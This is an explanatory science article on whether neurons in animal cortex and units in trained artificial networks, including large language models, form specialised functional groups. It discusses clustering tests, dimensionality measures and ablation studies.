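Counting selective neurons doesn't show whether an area's neurons form groups or mix properties at random. In the V3A recordings, 80% of the neurons were selective for visual stimuli and 57% were active in connection with saccades. If the two properties were independent, about 46% of neurons would have both, 34% only the visual selectivity, 11% only the saccade activity and 9% neither. The actual figures were 49%, 31%, 8% and 12%. Random mixing predicts nearly the same numbers, so these percentages aren't evidence of four types of neuron. Two separate groups would produce fewer neurons with both properties than independence predicts, but the recordings had slightly more.

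### PAIRS and the rat parietal cortex

In 2014, David Raposo, Matthew Kaufman and Anne Churchland published a test designed for this problem. They trained rats to judge whether a series of flashes, clicks or both came at a high or low rate, and recorded from neurons in the posterior parietal cortex, which receives signals from several senses.

Their test, the projection angle index of response similarity (PAIRS), treats each neuron as an arrow whose direction represents its response profile, after PCA has reduced the number of dimensions. It measures the angle between each arrow and its nearest neighbours. Neurons of the same type point in similar directions, so these angles should be small if there are types. The index compares the typical angle in the data with the typical angle between random arrows:

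PAIRS = (random angle − actual angle) / random angle

The index is 0 if the neurons are no more alike than random arrows and 1 if every neuron has exact copies. Of the two populations with identical PCA spectra, the grouped one has an index of 1 because each neuron's nearest neighbour is at 0°. The ungrouped one has an index of 0 because each neuron's nearest neighbour is at 45°, which is also the average for four random directions in a plane.

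Raposo and colleagues found no evidence that the neurons formed categories. The neurons' preferences for a choice or a sense, and the timing of their responses, seemed to be distributed randomly across the population. The population's activity also occupied different dimensions when the rats were deciding than when they were moving, so one undivided set of neurons could serve both purposes.

The result of such a test depends on how researchers draw the random arrows. If most neurons respond strongly to the animal's choice and weakly to everything else, their arrows will bunch around the choice axis. The angles between them will then be smaller than if the arrows pointed equally often in every direction, which can happen even when the neurons don't form distinct types. A later version called ePAIRS (the *e* stands for elliptical) therefore draws the random arrows from a single Gaussian cloud,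 stretched in the same directions as the data.

### Categories in the rat orbitofrontal cortex

Junya Hirokawa, Adam Kepecs and their colleagues used ePAIRS in a 2019 study and reached the opposite conclusion. They recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex, a frontal area involved in evaluating outcomes, while rats performed a task that combined odour judgements with differences in reward. The neurons fell into distinct groups, and each group's response profile matched a single quantity in a model of the rats' choices, such as the rat's confidence in its decision.

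The researchers also identified neurons that send their output to the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. These neurons carried the integrated value of an option. Because the researchers selected the neurons by their wiring, their shared response can't be an artefact of an algorithm that groups neurons with similar responses.

The Transmitter mentions a 2021 study that supports these findings. It also reports that the statistician Liam Paninski, a colleague of Posani's, objects that studies that find specialised neurons typically use a single electrode and may miss less active neurons nearby that respond to many things. But the two rat studies also differed in brain area and task, so both could be right.

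### Recordings from across the mouse cortex

Posani and colleagues tried to remove such differences by applying one analysis to many areas in one species during one task. They used recordings of nearly 14,000 neurons from 43 regions of the mouse cortex, published by the International Brain Laboratory, a consortium of neuroscience groups. Each mouse saw a striped image on the left or right of a screen and received water if it turned a wheel to bring the image to the centre. In some blocks of trials, the image appeared on the left 80% of the time, and in others on the right 80% of the time.

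For each neuron, the researchers fitted a model that predicted its firing during a trial from eight variables: the type of block, the side and contrast of the image, the mouse's choice, the outcome, the speed of the wheel, whisking and licking. The models all shared a small set of basic time courses, which reduced the risk of fitting noise. The researchers then added up each variable's effect over time to give each neuron a selectivity profile of eight numbers.

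On average, the model explained 16% of the variance in a neuron's activity, substantially more than the neuron's average response in each condition did. The researchers excluded neurons that the model fitted poorly, then tested for groups only in regions with at least 50 neurons left, which were about 20 of the 43.

In each of those regions, they searched for groups with *k*-means. This algorithm places *k* centres among the points, assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. It always returns *k* groups, so the researchers needed to measure how good the groups were. They used the silhouette score, which in its standard form is

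*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

Here *a* is a point's average distance to the others in its own group, and *b* is its average distance to the points in the nearest other group. The overall score is the average over all points. For example, four neurons at positions 1, 2, 9 and 10 on a line clearly form two pairs, and their average score is 0.87. Four neurons at 1, 2, 3 and 4 have no natural division, but splitting them down the middle still gives an average score of 0.47.

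A score well above zero is therefore not evidence of groups. Posani and colleagues compared each region with artificial populations drawn from a single Gaussian cloud, which has no groups. Each artificial population had the same number of neurons, mean and covariance as the real one, so its cloud was stretched in the same way. The researchers ran the same procedure on these populations and calculated how many standard deviations the real score lay above the average score of the artificial ones.

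The algorithm divided neurons in the primary visual cortex into five groups. Two mainly reflected the type of block, two reflected whisking, and one combined the image's side and contrast with the mouse's choice. The algorithm also found similar groups in an artificial population that had no real ones, which is why this comparison was necessary. The visual cortex still scored higher than its artificial counterparts. The dorsal anterior cingulate area, a prefrontal region, also seemed to contain groups, but its score was no higher than chance.

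### Groups in three primary sensory areas

In the 2024 preprint, only three areas passed the test after correction for the number of areas: the primary visual cortex, the primary auditory cortex, and the part of the primary somatosensory cortex that represents the upper limb. Even in these areas, the groups were not well separated.

The groups also didn't correspond to simple sensory features. Posani and colleagues removed one variable at a time to see which ones the groups depended on. In the auditory cortex, the groups depended on reward and whisking, and in the somatosensory area, on the wheel and the mouse's choice. An area can therefore be categorical without its neurons specializing in sound or touch. The researchers suggest that the groups reflect separate streams of input, which later areas mix.

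They then compared their results with each area's position in a hierarchy derived from the cortex's wiring. Areas that mostly send signals to other areas are near the bottom, and areas that mostly receive them are near the top. These are rank correlations, which measure how consistently one quantity rises or falls with another:

| Property of the area | Correlation with position in the hierarchy |
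|---|---|
| Strength of grouping, from selectivity profiles | −0.63 |
| Strength of grouping, from average firing rates | −0.62 |
| Participation ratio | 0.75 |
| Number of conditions the activity distinguishes | 0.74 |

Grouping therefore weakened towards the cognitive end of the cortex, while the activity became higher-dimensional. The second row comes from a check that didn't rely on the eight-variable model.

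The researchers found groups when they pooled neurons from some areas that had shown none individually. The pooled somatomotor areas scored about 7 standard deviations above chance, and the pooled medial areas about 5. Pooling the lateral areas or the prefrontal areas still revealed no groups, but pooling all the cortical areas that lacked groups individually did. Areas with stronger anatomical connections also had more similar average selectivity profiles, with a correlation of 0.45.

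In the Zuckerman Institute's *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, Posani compares the pattern to a map of voters' opinions, where regions differ clearly from one another but each contains people with many different views. This would reconcile the study with the evidence for specialised regions from brain scans and lesions, because areas can differ in function without the neurons inside each area falling into functional types.

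However, pooling also gives the test more neurons, which makes weak groups easier to detect. This could explain some of the reappearance, rather than differences between areas. The prefrontal areas are more informative here because they showed no groups even with the larger sample.

### Why tight groups limit dimensionality

The earlier limit of 20 dimensions for 20 uniform types is one case of a general rule that *k* uniform groups allow at most *k* dimensions. If all the neurons in each group respond identically, each group behaves like one large neuron, and the activity matrix has at most *k* different rows.

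Real groups are looser than this. Posani and colleagues derived a formula for the highest participation ratio we can expect from *k* groups at random positions:

PR<sub>max</sub> = *Mk*(1 + *σ*²)² / (1 + *M* + *k*(1 + *σ*²)²)

*M* is the number of conditions, and *σ* is the spread of neurons within a group relative to the spread of the groups' centres. With 16 conditions, the formula gives:

| Number of groups | *σ* = 0 | *σ* = 0.5 | *σ* = 1 | *σ* = 2 |
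|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 7.8 | 13.7 |
| 8 | 5.1 | 6.8 | 10.4 | 14.7 |

Four tight groups allow about three effective dimensions, and four loose ones allow nearly 14.

Low dimensionality doesn't imply that neurons form groups, because the ungrouped population of four neurons also had only two dimensions. Posani and colleagues mention theoretical work in which restricting a recurrent network's activity to a few dimensions implied a small number of functional types, but that link must depend on further assumptions about the network.

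To test their formula on the recordings, the researchers first had to determine how many conditions the activity in each area distinguished. They combined four variables with two values each (the image's side, its contrast, the type of block and the amount of whisking) to get 16 conditions. They then used a linear decoder to try to distinguish each pair of conditions based on the neurons' activity. When the decoder failed, they merged the two conditions and repeated the test. The number of conditions left ranged from 5 in the somatosensory area for the nose to 16 in the secondary motor cortex.

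The formula predicted the participation ratio of the remaining conditions fairly well. Predicted and measured values had a correlation of 0.72 and a slope of 1.03, though the slope's standard error was 0.28. But the number of distinguishable conditions alone correlated more strongly with the measured values, at 0.81. Much of the formula's success may therefore come from this number, with the groups adding little.

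The researchers also report a correlation of −0.75 between grouping and the participation ratio. Here they plotted the silhouette score without subtracting the score of the artificial populations. A cloud of neurons that stretches mainly along one direction has a low participation ratio, and it can have a high silhouette score without any groups, as in the example of the four evenly spaced neurons. The correlation is consistent with a trade-off between groups and dimensions, but stretched clouds could produce some of it even without a trade-off.

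### Shattering dimensionality

The participation ratio measures how evenly the variance is spread. Shattering dimensionality measures more directly how useful the activity is to other cells. It is the fraction of all possible equal two-way splits of a set of conditions that a linear decoder can perform.

A red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square can be split into two pairs in three ways: by colour, by shape, or with the red circle and blue square in one pair and the other two shapes in the other. Neurons 1 to 3 in the original activity matrix support only the first two splits, so their shattering dimensionality, the fraction of splits they support, is 2/3. Adding neuron 4 raises it to 1.

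Shattering dimensionality can be high even when the participation ratio is low. If four conditions lie along a straight line, a decoder can make only one of the three possible splits into pairs, separating the first two from the last two, so the shattering dimensionality is 1/3. Moving the points slightly off the line in different directions can make all three splits possible while hardly changing the participation ratio, provided the shifts are large compared with the noise.

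There are 6,435 ways to split 16 conditions into equal halves, so Posani and colleagues tested 200 random splits in each area. They counted a split as successful if the decoder was right at least 65% of the time (guessing would give 50%). In nearly every area, including the primary sensory ones, about 90% or more of the splits succeeded. In The Transmitter, Stefano Fusi, one of the study's senior researchers, says this is useful because downstream cells can compute many different functions from the same activity, so the brain needn't relearn its representation whenever the task changes.

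This score is relative to what each area distinguishes, because the researchers had already merged the conditions that the area couldn't tell apart. An area with 5 distinguishable conditions could therefore score as highly as one with 16. The participation ratios were much less uniform, and none was much above 6 out of a possible 15. The preprint's title called the activity "always high-dimensional". According to the Zuckerman Institute, the title of the version published in *Nature* in 2026 calls it "highly separable", which describes this result more accurately. The Transmitter's *Dimensionality* (2026) warns that neuroscience could go astray by emphasising one interpretation of dimensionality.

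The primary visual cortex had both functional groups and high shattering dimensionality, because neurons within its groups still differed from one another. High shattering dimensionality therefore also isn't evidence against groups, and it doesn't require a special design. Posani and colleagues point out that random connections followed by a nonlinear response already produce activity with close to the maximum number of dimensions.

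### What the test for groups can miss

The Gaussian comparison is stricter than looking for clumps by eye, but an area that fails it may still have types. Two equally common types produce a distribution with a single peak if their averages differ by less than two within-type standard deviations, so real types could be very hard to find. Many small types could also fill the space so evenly that they resemble one cloud.

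The test is less likely to detect groups when it has fewer neurons, and some areas had only slightly more than 50. With about 20 areas, correcting for multiple comparisons also means that an area passes only if chance would produce its result less than about once in 400 tries. The count of three areas with groups therefore depends partly on the threshold, though the decline along the hierarchy does not. That decline could still be misleading if the areas near the top had fewer usable neurons.

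Passing the test doesn't prove that types exist either, because selectivity profiles in a single continuous population need not follow a Gaussian distribution. If most neurons respond weakly and a few respond very strongly to one variable or another, the cloud will have long arms that *k*-means can label as separate groups. Thura and colleagues faced the same difficulty with the two clouds in the monkey's motor cortex.

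The choice of variables is a larger limitation. An analysis can separate neurons into types only by the variables it measures, and the mice performed one fairly simple task. Hirokawa's groups differed in how they represented confidence and value, but the mouse study's eight variables included neither. One orbitofrontal area had enough mouse neurons for the test and showed no groups, but this isn't a failed replication of the rat result.

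Some of the mixing might also come from the task. A mouse that chooses a side also turns the wheel, so a neuron that responds only to movement may appear to respond to choice as well. Fitting all the variables together reduces this problem but does not remove it. The researchers had to leave choice out of the dimensionality analysis because the mice rarely made certain choices in some conditions. They also reduced whisking, which varies continuously, to high or low. Finer distinctions or more variables could reveal additional dimensions.

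Fusi accepts that neurons may behave differently in more emotional or realistic situations, according to The Transmitter. His group is working with researchers at Caltech to look for the same pattern in humans.

### Evidence from other tasks and species

Several recent findings suggest that groups exist where the mouse study would not have found them. Rediff's *Unlocking Brain's Flexibility* (2026) reports clusters of neurons in the prefrontal cortex that perform the same computation in different tasks. In one task, a cluster might store what an animal has seen, and in another, what it plans to do. Its neurons would seem to have mixed selectivity if we looked only at which variables they respond to, but they would still form a module with a consistent function. A study with only one task can't detect this consistency.

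Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026) report in *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context* that humans have separate populations of neurons for what a person is seeing and the context in which it appears. Other human results, from Benjamin Hayden's group, point the other way. The group found that risky choices involved a diverse population of neurons, according to The Transmitter, whereas many researchers had thought these choices depended on a cluster of neurons representing abstract value.

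The rise in dimensionality along the hierarchy may not be universal either. In *Gradual progression from sensory to task-related processing in cerebral cortex*, von Nicolai, Brincat and colleagues found that dimensionality fell along the hierarchy in monkeys, which fits Barrett and Miller's account of compression. The tasks could explain the difference. The monkeys had to sort many colours, movements and shapes into a few categories, so the frontal cortex could discard most of the detail. The mouse conditions combined an image with movement and recent experience, and an early sensory area has less need to distinguish such combinations.

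As macaques learned a new rule from scratch, their prefrontal activity changed from high-dimensional and randomly mixed to low-dimensional and selective for the rule. Whether an area looks structured could therefore also depend on the stage of learning, even with the same neurons and nearly the same wiring.

Neurons also differ in their genes and connections, and these differences probably affect their responses. Posani and colleagues suggest that biological types of neuron may not correspond closely to the variables in a task, or may not be sharply distinct from one another. They cite a study of the visual cortex in which neurons varied continuously along an axis of gene activity, and a neuron's position on that axis was related to how its firing changed with the animal's behavioural state.

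Churchland, who helped collect the mouse recordings, told The Transmitter that a less structured cortex would be easier to build because axons wouldn't need precise targets. The neurons that Hirokawa's group traced to the striatum suggest that some outputs are more selective. If neurons with different targets carry different signals, an area's wiring could reveal functional groups whose responses are too similar for a clustering algorithm to separate.

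## Specialised units in trained networks

Neuroscientists looking for functional groups can record only a fraction of an area's neurons, usually during a single task. In an artificial network, researchers can record or ablate any unit during any task the network can perform, so they can test directly whether ordinary training produces functional modularity.

### Twenty tasks in one recurrent network

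In an early example from 2019, cited by Han and colleagues, neuroscientists at New York University, Columbia and Stanford trained recurrent networks of 256 units on 20 tasks modelled on animal experiments. The tasks included responding towards or away from a stimulus, remembering a direction during a delay, and choosing the stronger of two stimuli. A separate set of inputs indicated which task to perform.

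To measure how much a unit took part in a task, they calculated its task variance (TV), which is the variance of its noise-free response across the task's conditions. A unit that responds identically in every condition has a task variance of zero. The fractional task variance compares a unit's involvement in two tasks, A and B:

FTV = (TV<sub>A</sub> − TV<sub>B</sub>) / (TV<sub>A</sub> + TV<sub>B</sub>)

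A unit's fractional task variance (FTV) is 1 if its response varies only in task A, −1 if it varies only in task B, and 0 if it varies equally in both. A unit with task variances of 0.9 and 0.1 has an FTV of 0.8. FTV does not depend on which stimuli the unit prefers, so two units with opposite preferences can have the same value.

In two of the tasks, the network received a pair of stimuli through two input channels. One task required it to choose the stimulus that was stronger in the first channel and ignore the second channel, and the other task required the reverse. Most units in an example network fell into three groups, with FTVs near 1, −1 and 0. Ablating the first group made the network fail the first task, but it could still perform the other decision tasks. Ablating the second group had the same effect on the second task. These two results show a double dissociation between the tasks.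 Ablating the third group, which both tasks used, impaired performance on all the decision tasks.

Across all 20 tasks, *k*-means divided the units into about 15 clusters. Because *k*-means always returns clusters, the ablations are better evidence of specialisation. They showed, for example, that one cluster was specialised for the family of tasks that require a response in the opposite direction to the stimulus. The clusters tended to serve a process shared by several tasks.

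The researchers then trained 256 networks with different settings. The activation function, which each unit applies to its summed input, mattered most. With functions whose output can keep growing, more than 80% of the networks formed more than five clusters. With functions that level off, about 80% formed only two, the lowest number the algorithm allowed. The researchers could not explain the difference.

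The order of training also mattered. The clear groups appeared in networks trained on all the tasks in random order. Other networks learned one task after another, with a technique that protects the weights most important for earlier tasks, and most of their units took part about equally in the two decision tasks. Recordings from the frontal cortex of monkeys performing similar tasks were more like the results from these sequentially trained networks, with a single broad peak of FTVs and no separate groups.

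### Face and object recognition

In 2022, Dobs, Martinez and colleagues reported a similar division in convolutional networks trained to recognise both faces and objects (*Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*). The networks performed both tasks well and separated them into distinct pathways, although nothing in their design favoured this. According to a talk abstract on the seminar site World Wide, networks separated the tasks less when the researchers replaced faces with food or cars, for which the human brain apparently has no specialised region. However, neuroscientists have reported food-selective regions, so cars are now the better comparison.

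Distinct pathways are much stronger evidence of specialisation than face-selective units. In *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks*, Song, Baek and colleagues (2020) measured responses to faces and 15 other classes of image in AlexNet, an image classifier. They found face-selective units even when the network was untrained and its weights were randomly shuffled. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* cites earlier work that used random networks to classify images. Training may therefore contribute little to the selective units in a trained network, so any claim that training produced selectivity needs an untrained network as a baseline.

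Networks trained on both face and object tasks do not strictly separate faces from objects. Gupta and Dobs (2025), in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, trained networks on several combinations of these tasks. Those optimised for both developed something like pareidolia, the human tendency to see faces in objects.

### Separate weights for the same job

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for modules among weights instead of units. They argued that a unit can merely carry signals for several functions while different weights do the computation for each.

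Their method starts with a trained network and freezes its weights. It then trains a mask, which keeps some weights and removes the rest, to perform one chosen function. The training minimises

error + *α* Σ *l*ᵢ

where a higher *l*ᵢ makes the mask more likely to keep weight *i*, and *α* sets the penalty for keeping weights. A weight should survive only if the function needs it.

Csordás and colleagues used these masks to test whether a network uses different weights for different functions (specialisation) and whether it uses the same weights wherever it performs the same function (module reuse).

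One test of specialisation used networks trained to add or multiply two numbers, depending on an instruction. The masks that picked out the weights for each operation shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the layers between. When only the weights for one operation were kept, a feedforward network tended to perform that operation whatever the instruction. A recurrent network tended to give invalid answers, so its two operations were probably less separate.

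To test reuse, they gave networks four numbers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and trained them to output *a* + *b* and *c* + *d* through separate sets of units. One adding module could in principle do both sums. These are the feedforward network's average accuracies, in percent:

| Weights kept | *a* + *b* | *c* + *d* |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 100 |
| Only those in the mask for *a* + *b* | 100 | 1 |
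| All except those in the mask for *a* + *b* | 20 | 94 |
| Only those in the mask for *c* + *d* | 1 | 100 |
| All except those in the mask for *c* + *d* | 92 | 21 |

The table shows a fairly clean double dissociation, but the network had learned addition in both modules, each for different inputs. So even when a double dissociation reveals separate parts, those parts may do the same kind of work.

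Networks also failed to reuse weights when they learned to recognise handwritten digits whose pixels had been rearranged differently for each task. They could have undone each rearrangement by relearning only the first layer, but they shared few weights between tasks until they began to run out of unused ones.

Csordás and colleagues suggest that reuse is hard to learn because the same weights must both send information to the right place and transform it. They found that sharing depended more on whether two functions used the same inputs and outputs than on whether the functions were alike. This could explain why the 20-task recurrent networks did develop clusters shared by several tasks, since all the tasks used the same stimulus inputs and response outputs.

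Other work on networks trained on several tasks has also found reuse. *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces* describes such reuse as an established result. In *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, networks learned five kinds of choice, and four of them produced largely overlapping patterns of activity. The fifth, which presented the options one after another and so required working memory, produced a distinct pattern.

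The masks also revealed specialisation in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. When the researchers trained a mask without images from one class, accuracy on that class fell sharply, while accuracy on the other classes hardly changed. Without the weights specific to aeroplanes, the network labelled aeroplanes as birds or ships, which also tend to appear against blue backgrounds. Hod and colleagues had found almost no specialisation for classes in densely connected clusters of neurons. The weights that serve a class may not form a dense cluster, so a search based on wiring could miss them.

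Training a mask searches an enormous number of possible subnetworks, so it could find one that performs a function in a way the intact network never did. Removing the selected weights and testing what fails, as in the third and fifth rows of the table, is therefore better evidence than showing that those weights can perform the function on their own.

### Language units in language models

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied the standard localiser for the human language network to 18 language models. They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 nonwords, and recorded the output of each unit in every layer. They ranked the units by how much more strongly each responded to sentences than to nonwords. A Llama model with 8 billion weights has 131,072 of these units, so the top 1% contains about 1,300.

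The researchers ablated units in ten of the models. Models missing the top 1% of language units continued "The quick brown fox" with gibberish. Models missing the same number of random units still produced the familiar ending, except that one replaced the dog with a lamb. Ablating only 0.125% of the units lowered scores on three sets of language tests. The standardised effect size was large, at 0.8, compared with 0.1 for random units. The language units also responded more to ordinary sentences than to arithmetic or computer code.

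This is a single dissociation at best. Petersen (2025), a news article from EPFL, the Swiss university where the work was done, quotes senior researcher Martin Schrimpf as saying the group had not tested whether other abilities survived. Damage to something every task needs, such as the ability to produce coherent output, would also ruin the language tests.

AlKhamissi and colleagues had less success with localisers for reasoning. They used the contrasts that identify the human multiple-demand and theory-of-mind networks, and again ablated the top 1% of units. Only three of the ten models did worse on difficult mathematics problems after losing the multiple-demand units than after losing random units. In four models, losing the theory-of-mind units specifically affected performance on questions about false beliefs. According to Han and colleagues, AlKhamissi's group later found units that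 respond to different forms of reasoning, but did not test whether the sets overlapped or affected performance.

Researchers have also looked for specialisation within language. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues localised the units most responsive to 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models. They found that different kinds of agreement, such as between a subject and its verb, relied on shared units (*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*). *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) ablated neurons important for particular parts of speech. This changed the part of speech in 46.3% of cases for verbs and 22.3% for nouns, compared with less than 5% when random neurons were ablated. This comparison doesn't show that ablating the verb neurons leaves nouns intact.

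A broader division separates knowledge of a language from what people use it for. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) defines formal linguistic competence as the computations within the human language network, which cover the rules and patterns of language. Functional competence includes reasoning and recalling facts. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2026) compared the parts of language models that perform formal and functional tasks. Han and colleagues report that Hanna's group found some separation, but object that the functional category combines abilities that depend on several brain networks.

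### Attribution patching

In August 2026, Han and colleagues tested whether language models separate these abilities from one another as well as from language. They used 46 tasks in four domains. Each task consisted of minimal pairs, which are two versions of a problem that differ slightly but have different answers:

| Domain | Tasks | Example of a minimal pair | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | "The actresses …" or "The actress …" | stand / stands |
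| Formal reasoning | 20 | 132 − 129 or 130 − 129 | 3 / 1 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | Whether a bottle or a brick is easier, or harder, to stack | brick / bottle |
| Social reasoning | 9 | How Ali feels after winning, or losing, a competition | joyful / sad |

The formal tasks included arithmetic, logic and predicting the output of short computer programs. The researchers tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters (weights and other trained numbers), from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families. They included a task for a model only if the model solved both versions in at least 60% of pairs, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

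The most direct way to find the neurons that matter would be to run a model on the original problem, replace one neuron's activation with its value from the alternative problem, and see how far the model's preference for the original answer falls. But the smallest of the six models has 1.3 million neurons to test. Attribution patching estimates the effect of every replacement at once. The score for neuron *i* is

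attributionᵢ = (*z*ᵢ<sup>original</sup> − *z*ᵢ<sup>alternative</sup>) × ∂*L*/∂*z*ᵢ

Here *z*ᵢ is the neuron's activation on each version. *L* is the model's score for the original answer minus its score for the alternative, before it converts scores to probabilities. The last term, the gradient, is how quickly *L* changes with the neuron's activation.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 for "actresses" and 1 for "actress", and a gradient of 0.2. Its attribution is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4, so changing its activation from 3 to 1 should lower the preference for "stand" by about 0.4. Attribution is low for a neuron that detects plural nouns without affecting the verb, because its gradient is near zero, and for one that affects the verb but responds equally to both nouns, because the difference in its activations is zero.

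The method assumes that *L* changes linearly between the two activations. The estimate may be wrong if it doesn't, so Han and colleagues then made real replacements. They scored only the neurons in the feed-forward part of each layer, which processes each token separately, and only at the last token before the answer. The analysis therefore doesn't cover attention heads, such as those in the copying community that Wang found in GPT-2.

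### Separation between four domains

For each task, Han and colleagues selected the 0.1% of neurons with the highest scores, or 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. The average overlap was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. An algorithm that grouped tasks by overlap, without knowing their domains, largely recovered the four domains, with an agreement of 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

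In the ablation tests, the researchers took the top neurons for one task and replaced their activations while the model performed another. The replacement values came from the alternative version of the second task's problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and 2.5 points when they didn't. The results for each domain were:

| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Drop from ablating the domain's own neurons | Drop this caused in other domains | Drop from ablating other domains' neurons |
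|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

Language shows the clearest double dissociation. Ablating the language neurons hardly affected reasoning, and ablating the reasoning neurons hardly affected language. The dissociation is weakest for social reasoning, whose neurons mattered only about twice as much to social tasks as the neurons of other domains did. Neither ablation comparison for social reasoning was statistically significant.

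The average of 25.9 points also depends heavily on the formal reasoning domain, whose 20 tasks supply 380 of the 580 within-domain combinations. If each domain counted equally, the average would be about 19 points.

In every model, overlap was higher within domains (11.1% to 14.2%) than across them (2.3% to 3.5%), so the result is unlikely to come from a peculiarity of one model or one company's training methods.

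The separation between kinds of reasoning is also clearer than in the work of AlKhamissi and colleagues, whose ablations covered models of up to 13 billion parameters. Han and colleagues used larger models and chose neurons by their estimated effect on the answer rather than by their selectivity. Either difference could explain the clearer result.

The neurons for all four domains lay mostly in the same middle and late layers, although language neurons were also common in the early ones. A module in this sense is a scattered set of neurons, more like the categorical populations that neuroscientists look for within a cortical area than like a patch of cortex.

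### How separate the neurons are

An overlap of 12.9% is low for tasks that supposedly share a module, since it means that two tasks in the same domain have only about 23% of their top neurons in common. Each of the four domains therefore looks more like a group of partly overlapping sets of neurons than one fixed set.

Tasks in different domains share about 6% of their top neurons. Two random sets of the same size would share only about 0.1%, so the overlap between domains is also far above chance. Some of the overlap may arise because important neurons are concentrated in the same layers, but some neurons probably contribute to several domains.

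The threshold of 0.1% also makes the domains look more separate than they would if the researchers counted more neurons. The overlaps below are averages over the six models, and the drops in accuracy come from one of them, Qwen2.5-32B:

| Neurons selected for each task | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Drop within domains | Drop in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
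| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

At every threshold, the difference between the domains was statistically significant. But at the 5% threshold, within-domain overlap was only 1.4 times as high as cross-domain overlap. Larger sets overlap more by chance, but the overlap expected by chance between sets of 5% is only about 2.6%. Ablating the top 5% did more than twice as much damage within a domain as ablating the top 0.1%. Much of the computation must therefore depend on neurons outside the top 0.1%, and those neurons are less specialised.

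The size of the drops also depends on the kind of ablation. Substituting activations from the alternative problem removes information and also pushes the model towards the wrong answer. Han and colleagues repeated the test in Qwen2.5-32B using each neuron's average activation instead. The drop within formal reasoning shrank from 32.9 points to 8.0, within language from 19.6 to 6.2, within physical reasoning from 14.9 to 1.8, and within social reasoning from 5.6 to 1.9. The drops in other domains were smaller, at 0.6 points, so the separation between domains remained. These neurons carry the information that distinguishes one answer from the other, but the model can evidently manage without most of what they contribute, especially in physical and social reasoning.

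Qwen2.5-32B's answers to a question about how a rubber band would change if left in a hot car also show a double dissociation. With the top 5% of language neurons set to zero, the answer had grammatical errors but the physics was correct. With the physical reasoning neurons set to zero, the grammar was fine but the physics was wrong. This example illustrates the averages, but it covers only one question.

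### Shared vocabulary and formats

Tasks in one domain use similar words, so the model might use the same neurons for them because of shared vocabulary rather than shared reasoning. To check this, Han and colleagues measured the similarity of the tasks' prompts in four ways, ranging from counting shared words to comparing numerical representations of whole sentences. Grouping the tasks by prompt similarity recovered the four domains less well than grouping them by neuron overlap, with a best agreement of 0.39 compared with 0.78.

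They also tested whether belonging to the same domain predicted neuron overlap after accounting for each kind of similarity. It always did, but the estimated effect was 0.14 when they controlled for the meaning of whole sentences, compared with 0.38 or more for the other three measures. Similar meaning therefore seems to explain some, but not all, of the overlap.

These controls don't fully account for task format. Eight of the nine arithmetic tasks are four kinds of problem, each presented once in digits and once in words. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, with two solved examples before the question. A stricter test would count such similar tasks as one, or give tasks from different domains the same format.

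The type of answer could also affect which neurons score highly. Attribution patching measures each neuron's influence on the choice between two answers, just before the model gives one. A neuron in a late layer that is specialised for producing numbers could favour one number over another, and so score highly in both addition and multiplication, without doing either calculation.

### The comparison with GPT-2

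As another check, Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters). It solved both versions of 77% of the language pairs, but only 3% of the formal, 5% of the physical and 9% of the social ones. The last three scores are below the 25% expected from guessing because GPT-2 usually chose the same answer for both versions.

GPT-2 separated language from the other domains, but it did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from one another. If the wording of the problems alone explained the separation between domains, GPT-2 should have separated them all. Its within-domain overlap was 2.7 times its cross-domain overlap, compared with at least 3.5 times in each larger model. Without the language tasks, GPT-2's ratio fell to 1.6 and was only borderline significant.

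This is good evidence that the separation depends on more than the prompts, but weaker evidence that it comes from reasoning. When a model gives the same answer to both versions, attribution patching has little task-relevant contrast to detect, whether that contrast would have come from reasoning or from neurons that favour a type of answer. GPT-2 is also far smaller than the other models and was not trained to follow instructions. It would be more informative to follow one model through training and see whether the domains separate as it learns to solve the tasks.

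### Borrowed domains and older models

Han and colleagues took their four domains from neuroscience and chose tasks to represent them. Recovering those domains from neuron overlap shows that the division fits these 46 tasks, but another set of tasks could reveal different boundaries. The grouping algorithm also had to return exactly four groups, so it could not show whether a different number would fit better.

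The researchers acknowledge that many of the tasks have never been tested in brain scans. They assigned moral judgements to the theory-of-mind network, for example, because of what that network generally does. The claim that tasks sharing a brain network also share neurons in a language model therefore rests partly on an assumption about which brain networks the tasks use. Scanning people while they perform the same 46 tasks would test that assumption.

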